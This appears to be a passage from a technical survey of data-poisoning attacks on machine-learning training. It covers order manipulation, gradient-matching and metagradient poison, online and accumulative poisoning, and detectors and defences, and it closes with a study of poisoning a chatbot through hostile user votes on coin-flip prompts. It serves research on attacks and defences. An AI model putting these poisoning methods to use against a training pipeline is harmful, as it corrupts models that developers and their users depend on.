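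In a more selective version, the attacker waits for a batch in which one class is unusually common by chance. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, but in 200 epochs with random batches of 64, one or two batches should have about 30% of their images from a given class. When Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied two such batches at the old learning rate, the model put 26–37% of test images in the chosen class, depending on the class, instead of about 10%. In another version, the attacker collects gradients from many threads that have all read the same parameters and applies them one after another. This doesn't require an old learning rate, but it takes far more threads because each update is small.

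The attacker has to act near the end of training, because further normal training can repair the damage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues measured the damage by applying malicious updates directly to a trained model. They used a separate prototype to show that the scheduling works on enclave hardware, but did not attack a complete training run inside an enclave.

### Shifting accuracy between groups

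A chosen order can also make a model less accurate for one group of people while barely changing its overall accuracy. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict whether people had high incomes and compared the error rates for men and women. Across 50 runs with the same shuffles but different starting parameters, the gap between those error rates rose and fell at nearly the same epochs, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. When the runs had the same starting parameters but different shuffles, the correlation was 0.04.

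The last batches in training had the most influence. Ganesh and colleagues trained networks for one more epoch on the same data, reordered so that the final batches had a fixed ratio of high to low earners among women. They put the examples that didn't fit the ratio at the start. A ratio of 1:1 narrowed the fairness gap about as much as methods designed to improve fairness. A ratio of 1:3 widened it, even in networks trained with those methods, and had little effect on overall performance. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the networks' predictions for them were the least certain, which is probably why order affected them most.

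This attack uses every example exactly once, but it regroups and reorders them. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists unfairness between groups among the possible aims of an attacker who tampers with the random choice of batches. The main experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the size of the effect in a modern large model is unclear.

### Tests on newer models

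No one seems to have published a test of these attacks on a large language model from 2025 or 2026. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of reordering alone, used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, no gradient passes through it and it may never recover. To push units into this state, the attacker picks the first training examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives a layer's weights the lowest sum.

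Putting 100 chosen images ahead of the other 59,900 lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Li and colleagues ran each setting only once, and 20 chosen images lowered accuracy more than 50 did, so chance may explain part of this small effect. Adding 200 synthetic images with the same digit label lowered accuracy much more, usually to 86–88%, even though the training set was shuffled.

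The closest recent work on language models, *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025), uses saved information from one training run to estimate, without retraining, the parameters that a different order would have produced. The paper is not about attacks, but an attacker with the same information could use such estimates to search for harmful orders. No one has published an attempt to do so.

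The 2021 attack would also need changes to work on the main training run of a large language model. It uses the first epoch to collect data, but these models are often trained on most of their text only once. The attacker would have to hold back part of the stream and regroup the examples within it, or know the data beforehand. Language models also train on much larger batches, so random batches are more alike and their order has less effect. Fine-tuning is closer to the experiments because it often runs for several epochs on a small dataset.

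## What does an attacker gain by knowing the training order in advance?

An example's effect depends on when the model trains on it, so knowing the order in advance can greatly help an attacker who alters training examples. It may not help at all if the attacker can't choose which examples to alter.

### Four attackers with the same budget

Suppose a model trains once through a dataset whose contents the attacker already knows. He may alter a limited number of examples, each by a limited amount. Four attackers could have this same budget and differ only in what they know about the order or can do to it:

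- an attacker who must choose his changes before the shuffle
- an attacker who sees the order unfold, and can alter each example as it arrives but not later
- an attacker who knows the whole order before training starts
- an attacker who sets the order himself

Let $J(\delta,\pi)$ be the damage that the changes $\delta$ do under the order $\pi$, and let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ be the average over random orders. The best results for the four attackers, in the same sequence, satisfy

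$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi J(\delta,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\text{rules }\delta(\cdot)}\mathbb{E}_\pi J(\delta(\pi),\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\max_{\delta}J(\delta,\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}\max_{\delta}J(\delta,\pi),$$

where a rule decides on each example using only the part of the order seen so far. An attacker who watches the order unfold can ignore it and carry out a plan he made beforehand. One who knows the whole order can copy any rule of this kind. One who sets the order can pick the most damaging order, which is at least as good for him as the average one. But any of these inequalities can be an equality, so the argument doesn't prove a gap of any particular size.

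*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) makes a similar point about an attacker who falsifies the recent values that a forecaster feeds into a fixed model. If she must falsify each day's value on that day, her best attack can't beat the one she would choose after seeing all the values. The paper does not measure the difference. It does show that knowing the values is not enough, because across 1,000 random forecasting models, an attacker who knew every value but chose her changes one at a time did much worse than one who planned them together.

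### Five poisoned values in a hundred

The running estimate from earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, shows how large the gaps can be:

$$\theta\leftarrow0.9\,\theta+0.1\,z.$$

The estimate starts at 0 and receives 100 numbers. The clean numbers are all 0, and the attacker changes five of them to 10. A number with $k$ others after it has a weight of $0.1\times0.9^k$ in the final estimate, so each 10 adds $0.9^k$.

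If the five poisoned values come last, they shift the estimate by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.10. If they come first, 95 clean values follow them and the shift is only 0.0002. Under a random shuffle, the average shift is 0.50, the same as in an ordinary average of the 100 numbers. The shift varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of 0.45, but the chance that all five poisoned values land in the last five places is about 1 in 75 million.

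How the four attackers compare depends on what they may alter. The table gives the average final shift in three versions of the problem.

| Attacker | Any five of the 100 values | Five particular values | One of three unequal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses before the shuffle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.92 |
| Sees the order unfold | 4.10 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Knows the whole order | 4.10 | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| Sets the order | 4.10 | 4.10 | 5.00 |

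If the attacker may alter any five values, he doesn't need to know the order in advance, because he can count the values as they arrive and alter the last five. If he controls five particular values, such as his own contributions to a public dataset, he will set each of them to 10 whatever the order. Knowing the order then doesn't help him unless he can also choose it.

The last column comes from a smaller problem in which all four results differ. The learning rate is 1/2 and there are three values, A, B and C. The attacker may raise either A by up to 10 or B by up to 4, but can't alter C. Before the shuffle, A is the better choice. If the attacker watches the order unfold and sees A arrive first, altering it gains 1.25. Waiting for B gains 2 if B comes last and 1 if it comes second, or 1.5 on average, so the attacker waits. An attacker who knows the whole order also waits when A comes first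 and B last, but alters A when B comes second. Averaged over all orders, knowing the order in advance gains 0.04 more than watching it unfold.

A lower learning rate also makes knowing the order less valuable. With a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, five poisoned values out of 100 shift the estimate by 0.49 if they come last, 0.32 on average if shuffled, and 0.19 if they come first.

In this learner, a later position is always better for the attacker, so planning is easy. Neural networks are less simple. In the language model that Wang and colleagues studied, for example, a brief period at the start of training was also influential. An attacker who knew the order would still have to work out which positions mattered, probably by simulating the run. If he also knew the starting parameters and every other random choice, he could calculate each later state of the model himself and would learn nothing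 new by watching the real one.

### Poison that has to survive a shuffle

In two 2020 attacks on image classifiers, the attacker knows neither the training order nor the network's starting parameters. He wants the network to misclassify one particular photograph, for example to label a certain bird as a dog. He makes small changes to about 1% of the training images, which keep their correct labels. He doesn't change the photograph of the bird, so there is no trigger.

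*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) designs the poison by looking a short way ahead in training. The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate network and simulates two training steps on data that include the poison. He then calculates which changes to the poison's pixels would have made the surrogate more likely to classify the bird as a dog, and makes those changes.

Poison designed with a single surrogate overfitted to that network at that stage of training, and it failed on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, and restarted each one with new random parameters when it reached the end of its training. This forced the poison to work at any stage of training and from many starting points. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time on newly trained networks with different random seeds, depending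 on the network and the classes. Restarting the surrogates raised success modestly, from 51% to 60% in one comparison.

The poisoned images also did not depend on one another. The attack worked better when Huang and colleagues designed 5,000 images and used a random 500 than when they designed only 500 and used them all. An attacker can therefore use this method without knowing which of the images a developer will collect, or in what order.

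The outcome still varied from run to run. For one target bird, the attack succeeded on about half of 300 networks trained on the same poisoned data. The seeds changed the starting parameters as well as the training order, so this result doesn't show how much of the variation was due to order. But an attacker who knew every random choice in a run could simulate it in advance and try other poison if the attack failed in the simulation.

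Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, avoid simulating training steps. They start with the gradient that would teach a network the wrong label for the target photograph. They then adjust the poison so that its own gradients point in the same direction, by minimising

$$1-\cos\Bigl(\nabla L_{\text{target}},\ \sum_i\nabla L_{\text{poison},i}\Bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. As long as they roughly agree, a small step on the poison also teaches the network the wrong label, at any point in training. Geiping and colleagues matched the directions for only one trained network, but when a new network was trained on the poisoned data, the directions still agreed on average in every epoch. Shumailov and colleagues later used a similar idea to imitate poison with clean images.

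On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on newly initialised networks, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison on the same type of network. It worked 80% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with 0.05% of them poisoned.

Geiping and colleagues also found that poison can fail more often when training differs from what the attacker prepared for. Their poison always worked when the victim used the images exactly as they were, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly cropped and flipped them. Success rose to 91% when the researchers applied random crops and flips while designing the poison. Poison designed for one exact order might weaken in the same way when the order changes, but this experiment did not vary the order separately.

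### Poison computed through a whole training run

An attacker who knows the order could in principle do better by calculating how each poisoned pixel will affect the finished model through every step of the run. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made this calculation practical for much larger models than before. Let $z$ be the poisoned data, $s_t$ the state of the model and optimizer after step $t$, and $\phi(s_T)$ the loss of the finished model on some validation images. The metagradient is the slope of that final loss with respect to the poison:

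$$\frac{\partial\phi(s_T)}{\partial z}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z},$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the training step that turns $s_{t-1}$ into $s_t$. Each term takes the direct effect of the poison on one step and multiplies it by the effect of the resulting state on the final loss.

The metagradient calculation works backwards from the last training step and needs the training state at every earlier step. Storing all these states would take too much memory, so the program saves a few and recreates the rest by repeating parts of training. This only works if the repeated training uses the same batches in the same order. The metagradient is therefore specific to one run, and a different shuffle would give a different metagradient. For a run of 1,000 steps, the method could work with roughly 30 saved states but would have to run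 the training about four times.

Engstrom and colleagues, however, reshuffled the training set after each adjustment to the poison. They then trained a new network from random parameters, measured its accuracy, and used that run to compute the next metagradient. Each accuracy figure therefore comes from an order that the poison had not been fitted to. They lowered accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. These limits were looser than in the 2020 attacks, since the poisoned images could look like anything and their labels could change.

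They also had to modify the network, because in ordinary training a tiny change to the data can alter the result erratically, and metagradients were often infinite. They smoothed the response by changing how the network pools and normalises its internal values and by scaling down its output. When they added the finished poison to an ordinary network's training data, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

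Poison designed with order-specific gradients can work under a different order and seed, at least if the attacker uses many different runs to design it. It is unclear how much more damage it would do if the attacker knew the order of the run. The comparisons changed the order and the starting parameters together, and none tested poison on the exact run it was designed for. A direct test would design the poison for one run, add it to an exact repeat of that run, and then repeat the poisoned run with only the order changed. The difference in damage between the two repeats would show how much knowing the order helps the attacker.

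Besides the order, such an attacker would need the starting parameters, the random crops and the training code, because the calculation uses them too. He would also have to repeat the training several times for each adjustment to the poison, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model. An attacker without these resources would probably do better with poison that works in any order.

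### One altered value in several training rows

The attacks above assume that altering one example leaves the others as they were. This is often impossible in a time series. An autoregressive model with $p$ lags predicts each value from the $p$ values before it:

$$\hat x_t=\theta_1x_{t-1}+\theta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\theta_px_{t-p}.$$

To train an autoregressive model, a program turns the series into a table in which each row contains one value to predict, the target, and the $p$ values before it, the features. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone selling a company to a buyer who forecasts its profits from past quarters. The seller can shift sales from one quarter to another to make the forecasts look better. If the model has two lags, changing the third quarter's profit alters three rows, because that profit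 is the target in one row and a feature in the rows for the fourth and fifth quarters. In general, one altered value appears in up to $p+1$ rows, or fewer if it is near either end of the series.

An attacker can corrupt many training rows by altering a few values in a time series, because each value can appear in several rows. Suppose a series has 1,000 values and the model uses nine lags, which gives 991 rows. An attacker who alters 50 values, spaced at least ten apart, can change 500 of those rows, which is more than half. A defence that assumes most rows are clean would then fail, even though 95% of the original values are clean. Shuffling the rows makes no difference, because the altered values are already in them.

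The attacker also has less freedom than someone who could edit the table directly. With 100 values and five lags, the table has 95 rows of six entries, 570 in all, but the attacker can choose only 100 numbers. Alfeld and colleagues account for this by calculating how a change to the series alters the table and how a change to the table alters the fitted model, then multiplying the two effects.

The effects of one change on different rows can add up or cancel. Take a model with one lag, fitted by least squares, so that

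$$\theta=\frac{\sum_t x_t\,x_{t-1}}{\sum_t x_{t-1}^2}.$$

The next table shows how $\theta$ changes when an attacker raises the middle value of a five-value series by 0.1. In a real series, the change affects both rows that contain the value. The two columns before the last show what would happen if the attacker could change it in only one row.

| Series | Clean $\theta$ | Changed only as target | Changed only as feature | Changed in both rows |
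|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 0.974 | 0.998 |

In the first series, both effects raise $\theta$, so the attacker gains from the repetition. In the constant series, they almost cancel, and no change to the middle value can raise $\theta$ above 1. If that value is $x$, then $\theta=(2+2x)/(3+x^2)$, which is largest at $x=1$. The attacker could instead raise $\theta$ by increasing the last value, which appears only as a target.

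Least squares gives the same answer whatever order the rows are in, so knowing the training order would not help the attacker. The order of the original values in time does matter in this case.

### Keeping a recorded trajectory consistent

Records of a robot's movements have a similar structure. A world model predicts the robot's state after a given action, and a planning program uses these predictions to choose actions. The training data are usually transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. If they come from one continuous recording, or trajectory, each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended.

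Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacked the fine-tuning of world models. They first searched for a world model that would lead to bad plans while staying close to the real dynamics, then altered the next state in some recorded transitions so that the training gradients pointed towards that model, much as in Witches' Brew. If the victim keeps the transitions in order, an altered transition ends in a state that differs from the start of the next one, and a program that compares neighbouring transitions could find every such mismatch.

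To avoid this, Hu and colleagues also tested a version that changes the shared state in both places. The altered state then has to be believable as both the result of the previous action and the starting point for the next one. They measured the damage by the score of a simulated humanoid learning to walk.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of transitions selected for poisoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 868 ± 15 |
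| Poisoned, inconsistent | 10% | 775 ± 50 |
| Poisoned, consistent | 5% | 784 ± 19 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that consistency weakened the attack by leaving the attacker fewer free choices. This is plausible, but the scores only weakly support it. The consistent attack selected half as many transitions and lowered the score almost as much. But each selected state appears in two transitions, so both attacks may have altered a similar number of transitions. The consistent attacker could also change starting states, which the inconsistent attacker could not. The consistent poison stood out slightly more in its average relative deviation from a clean model's predictions, which was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for the inconsistent poison.

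Whether dependence helps or constrains an attacker depends partly on when he alters the data. The seller in the profits example changes the series before the program builds the table, so the program copies each false value into every row that needs it, and the copies agree. Someone who alters finished transitions has to keep the copies consistent himself or risk detection. If he could alter the recording before anyone cut it into transitions, the copies would agree there too. An altered state would still have to fit the actions before and after it, and any effects on different examples that point in opposite directions would still cancel.

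## What does an attacker gain by watching the model as it learns?

An adaptive attacker can keep adjusting his poison as the model changes. Engineers call this a control problem, and their methods can be used to work out how much he can gain from these adjustments.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, set up the problem as follows. At step $t$, the attacker sees the state, which consists of the model's parameters $\theta_t$ and the clean example $z_t$ that has just arrived. His action is to pass on an example $a_t$, which may differ from $z_t$, and the learner updates the model with it. Each step has a cost for him:

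$$g_t=\lambda\,g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t).$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it could be the loss on triggered inputs. The second term grows with the size of the change, so it can represent the risk of detection. The attacker chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two. He tries to minimise the total $\sum_t\gamma^t g_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

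Suppose the running estimate from earlier has a learning rate of 0.1, all the clean numbers are 0, and the attacker wants the estimate to be 1. His penalty at each step is $(1-\theta)^2+a^2$, and later penalties count as much as earlier ones. If he does nothing, the penalty is 1 per step. To hold the estimate at some value $v$, he has to send $v$ every time, for a penalty of $(1-v)^2+v^2$. This is smallest at $v=0.5$, where it is 0.5 per step. His best long-run plan is to send 0.69 first, to move the estimate quickly, and then gradually lower the number to 0.5.

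A greedy attacker considers only the next estimate. Adding 1 to a number moves that estimate by only 0.1, so large changes seem not worth making, and the estimate settles at 0.09. His loss is 0.83 per step, although he sees as much as the attacker who plans ahead.

### When only the final model matters

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two settings. In the semi-online setting, the developer trains on a stream but uses only the final model, so the attacker cares only about the final model. In the fully-online setting, the model is in use while it learns, as in a tool that predicts share prices, and the attacker tries to maximise the total damage over all steps.

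Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and may alter a limited number of examples. There are more than $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 examples out of 400, so he can't try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri tested three shortcuts:

- the incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the largest effect on his goal
- the interval attack looks for the best unbroken run of examples to alter
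- the teach-and-reinforce attack alters some examples at the start and spreads the rest evenly over the stream

They attacked simple linear classifiers on four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam, with streams of 400 examples. The incremental and interval attacks generally did best when attacks were scored only on the final model. Teach-and-reinforce did best when they were scored on the model at every step, because early damage affects more steps but fades unless it is reinforced.

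The best positions also depended on the learning rate. Attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream when the rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the start when it fell quickly. A quickly falling rate can give early data much more weight. In the running estimate, for example, a learning rate of $0.25/t$ at step $t$ gives the first of 400 numbers about 97 times as much weight in the final estimate as the last. Learners with quickly falling rates were also the easiest to damage.

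On every dataset except a synthetic one, these attacks clearly beat an attack that ignored the order and put poison at random positions. As a defence, Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging many recent models so that no prediction depends heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper knows the learning rule, the starting model and the data so far, but not the later examples or the distribution they come from. He uses model predictive control. At each step he samples possible future examples from those he has already seen, plans the best changes for the next $h$ steps, and carries out only the first. When the next example arrives, he plans again.

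They prove a limit on what his ignorance costs him. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the true probabilities of the examples and his estimates of them, and let $C_{\max}$ be the highest possible cost of one step. If he follows the best policy for his estimated distribution, his expected total cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

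If the stream draws from a finite set of examples, $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. But the bound is very loose. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discount used in the experiments, it is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, because the total cost can never exceed $100\,C_{\max}$ anyway. With 1,000 possible examples, the formula guarantees an $\varepsilon$ that small only after about 14 million observations.

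In practice, the attacker did much better than the bound requires. In one test, the victim was a clustering program that tracks the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and 1, the program started from −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push its estimates to −3 and 3. The table gives the total discounted cost over 500 steps.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
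| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Uses a policy learned in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows the whole future stream | 1,256 |

The planner made large changes early, when their drawbacks still outweighed their benefits, and later needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. The planner achieved over 99% of the saving available to an attacker who knew the future, compared with 11% for the greedy attacker. The policy learned in advance came from reinforcement learning on simulated streams, and it then chose each change without further planning.

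Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on ten streams made from real datasets, each 300 steps long. Planning worked as well as full knowledge of the future on the seven streams where the attacker could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, the attacker could look only 20 steps ahead, and the learned policy did better than planning. Each run was allowed up to 24 hours of computing, or about five minutes per example, so this kind of planning would be too slow for a fast stream or a large model.

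### How damage depends on the strength of the attack

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied a version simple enough to solve with algebra. One model, the teacher, supplies correct labels, and a second, the student, learns from them. The attacker wants the student to copy a third model, the target. He can't change the inputs, but he replaces each correct label $y$ with a mixture of it and the target's label $y^*$:

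$$y^{\dagger}=(1-a)\,y+a\,y^*.$$

A constant $C$ sets how much he pays for large changes, so a low $C$ means a strong attack. For a linear student and very large batches, training with the same $a$ at every step moves the student a fraction $d=a$ of the way from the teacher to the target. The attacker's cost per step is proportional to $Ca^2+(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at

$$a=d=\frac{1}{C+1}.$$

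The student therefore moves smoothly towards the target as the attack gets stronger, but its accuracy can collapse suddenly. Suppose the task has two classes and the target always gives the opposite of the teacher's answer. Accuracy stays at 100% until the student is halfway to the target, at $C=1$, and then drops to 0% because every answer has the wrong sign.

Small batches help the attacker. If he applies one value of $a$ to each batch of $P$ examples and chooses it after seeing the batch, the student's average final position is

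$$d=\frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C+1}.$$

At $C=1$, the student goes 75% of the way to the target when examples arrive one at a time, 55% with batches of 10 and 50% with very large batches. With single examples, the attacker can save his larger changes for inputs where the teacher and target disagree strongly, because those inputs move the student furthest. He can get the same advantage in large batches if he can choose a separate $a$ for every example. But if he can change only 10% of the labels in a large batch, the student goes about 9% of the way.

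Greedy attacks worked almost as well here as attacks with full knowledge of the future. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacker gives the next step extra weight to stand for all later ones. The right weight is roughly the number of steps the student takes to forget a change, which was 50 in their synthetic experiments. In the running-estimate example, the corresponding weight is 10, which raises the greedy attacker's value from 0.09 to 0.5, the same as the planner's. So an attacker who knows how quickly the model forgets may not need compute-intensive planning.

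Margiotta and colleagues then attacked image classifiers that distinguished between two digits or between cats and dogs. They trained two small models in full and only the last layer of two larger networks. In every case, accuracy fell steeply once the attack passed a critical strength, and smaller batches made the attack more effective. The tests included no defences, and they used randomly varied images from a fixed collection, so they don't cover drifting or correlated data.

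### Preparing a model for one bad batch

A developer who monitors accuracy would probably notice a steady decline and stop training. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to avoid this. Its early changes barely affect accuracy, but they make the model so sensitive to one later batch, the "trigger batch", that a single training step on it does severe damage. The trigger batch is training data, unlike a backdoor's trigger.

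If $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on separate validation data and $g_S$ is the trigger batch's gradient, a step on the trigger batch changes the validation loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}g_S.$$

Normally the two gradients roughly agree, so the step lowers the loss. The attacker's early changes move the model to a point where they conflict. To find the direction in which to move it, he computes

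$$H_{\text{val}}\,g_S+H_S\,g_{\text{val}},$$

which contains the same kind of Hessian-gradient products as the bracket, but added instead of subtracted. He then alters each early batch so that its gradient agrees partly with this direction and partly with the clean batch's own gradient, which keeps accuracy up.

The best-known result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them. Pang and colleagues first trained an image classifier normally on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. Poisoning a single update after that lowered its accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. When they instead spent 1,000 steps preparing the model for a clean trigger batch, its accuracy was still 82.09% just before that batch but fell to 27.66% just after it.

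In this simulation the attacker edited the gradients directly, which allows much more freedom than editing images. The server limited this freedom by clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. The next table shows accuracy after the final step at different clipping limits. The figures for the late update alone use the most damaging of four strengths tested, and those for the prepared model use the same strength as the result above.

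| Maximum gradient length | Late poisoned update alone | Clean trigger batch after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without clipping, the attacker needs no preparation, because one greatly enlarged gradient can reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Preparation is useful when the server limits the size of each step, since it lets the attacker spread the attack over many steps that stay within the limit. Very tight clipping prevents most of the damage, but it also slows normal training.

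The attack was much weaker when the attacker could only alter images. With changes of up to about 6% of the brightness range, a poisoned late batch alone lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 80.9%. After preparation, with the trigger batch updated along the way, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. The largest drop in these tests was 12 points, with stronger changes to the images and the optimizer's momentum raised from 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation. Someone who only supplies data could not change the momentum, and without that change the drop was 11 points.

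Pang and colleagues also checked the altered images with four anomaly detectors, which score how unusual an example looks compared with clean training data. On average, the preparatory images scored as more normal than images from an ordinary poisoning attack. Pang and colleagues did not report how many poisoned images each detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

### Detecting the preparation

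An image designed to manipulate the current model may affect an older copy differently. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, built a detector on this idea. It gives the same image to the current model and to a copy saved some epochs earlier, and measures how much their predicted probabilities differ. They call this difference Memorization Discrepancy.

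The difference grows for clean images too, because the model keeps learning, but it usually grows faster for poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the average difference was 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poisoned ones when the saved copy was 4 epochs old. When the copy was 28 epochs old, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. With another network, VGG-11, poisoned images had a slightly lower average than clean ones at most intervals up to 24 epochs, and stood out only from 28 epochs on. A defender who kept only recent copies could therefore miss the attack.

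Their defence keeps suspicious images but alters them in small steps that lower the model's loss, stopping once the discrepancy falls below a threshold. Adversarial training, an existing method, makes similar corrections to every image. The table compares the defences on CIFAR-10, where the model started at 86.3%.

| Defence | After clean data only | After preparation | After the trigger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
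| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Discrepancy-based correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new method did best under attack, but it beat clipping, a much simpler method, by only about two points, and by half a point on a dataset of house numbers. Its clearest advantage is over adversarial training, which harms the model when there is no attack. Preparation alone also lowered the undefended model's accuracy by more than 10 points here, so a monitor that tested accuracy after every batch should have detected it.

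An attacker who knows about the detector can limit how much his images change the discrepancy. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the strictest limit reduced the drop caused by the trigger batch from 30 points to 5. But they measured this on an undefended model, so it is unclear how many of these images the detector would have missed.

The model's parameters are another possible source of evidence, but a large update may come either from poisoned data or from clean data correcting the effect of earlier poison. For models that learn a series of tasks, Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, combine the last two updates into a score that cancels out the influence of everything before them. A high score therefore suggests that one of the last two tasks was poisoned. The score is suited to defending against an attacker who poisons only a few tasks. They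 also prove that if an attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all tasks, the family of learning methods they study cannot guarantee convergence in every case.

### Is it the watching that helps?

None of these experiments cleanly separates the gain from adapting to the model from the gain from acting late. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker acts late when that helps but doesn't adapt, since he can work out every change before the stream starts. Their results show that timing matters even when the attacker gets no feedback from the training run.

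Zhang and colleagues' attacker adapts mainly to the data. Their learner makes no random choices, so he can calculate the current model without looking at it. The attacker who knew the future data could have chosen all his changes in advance. He did only slightly better than the planner, so in this setting adapting made up for not knowing the later data.

In Margiotta and colleagues' tests, the best constant attack, which ignores both the data and the model, had a higher cost for the attacker than the greedy one. According to their formulas, its cost is about twice as high at $C=1$ when examples arrive one at a time. But once the student has settled, most of the greedy attacker's advantage comes from choosing which examples to alter, which a static attacker who knew the examples in advance could also do.

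The comparison in Pang and colleagues' work doesn't separate the effect of adapting to the model from the effect of poisoning more steps, because the prepared attack poisons 1,000 steps and the late attack poisons one. A fairer test would record the poison from one adaptive attack, insert it at the same steps of a new run with a different random seed, and compare the damage. If the copied poison did almost as much damage, watching the model would have added little.

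The attacks also assume very different kinds of access.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | The whole stream, its order and the learning rule | A limited number of examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | The learning rule, the starting model and the data so far | Any example as it arrives |
| Margiotta and colleagues | The current model and data, and how the model learns | Labels |
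| Pang and colleagues, altered images | The current model, the trigger batch and some validation data | Images in every batch, and momentum in some tests |
| Pang and colleagues, federated learning | The current model, the trigger batch and some validation data | Gradients sent to the server |

### Poisoning through user feedback

A chatbot's users normally can't see its parameters or edit its training examples, but they can write prompts and vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a hostile user could do with this access when a developer trains on the votes.

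The user can't write the model's answers, so he tells it to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads and a false one on tails. He then votes for the false statement and against the true one. If the model never gave the false statement, he couldn't vote for it, and if it always did, his votes would teach it little. In tests of such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time.

Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them hostile. The hostile feedback promoted false claims, such as that an invented animal, the wag, exists. Before the attack, the model chose false claims of this kind in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the hostile prompts had also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

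The attack worked less well when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, even when 40% were hostile, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 votes were hostile, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 hostile votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to replace what it has already learned.

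Ordinary feedback did not dilute the attack much. In multiple-choice questions about fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time with no poisoning, and 73% of the time after training on 100 hostile votes and 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the total, so a larger user base may offer less protection than expected. But the result depends on the training method. The main tests used KTO, which trains on separate votes for and against. With DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, the reported effect on claims about invented animals was only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones.

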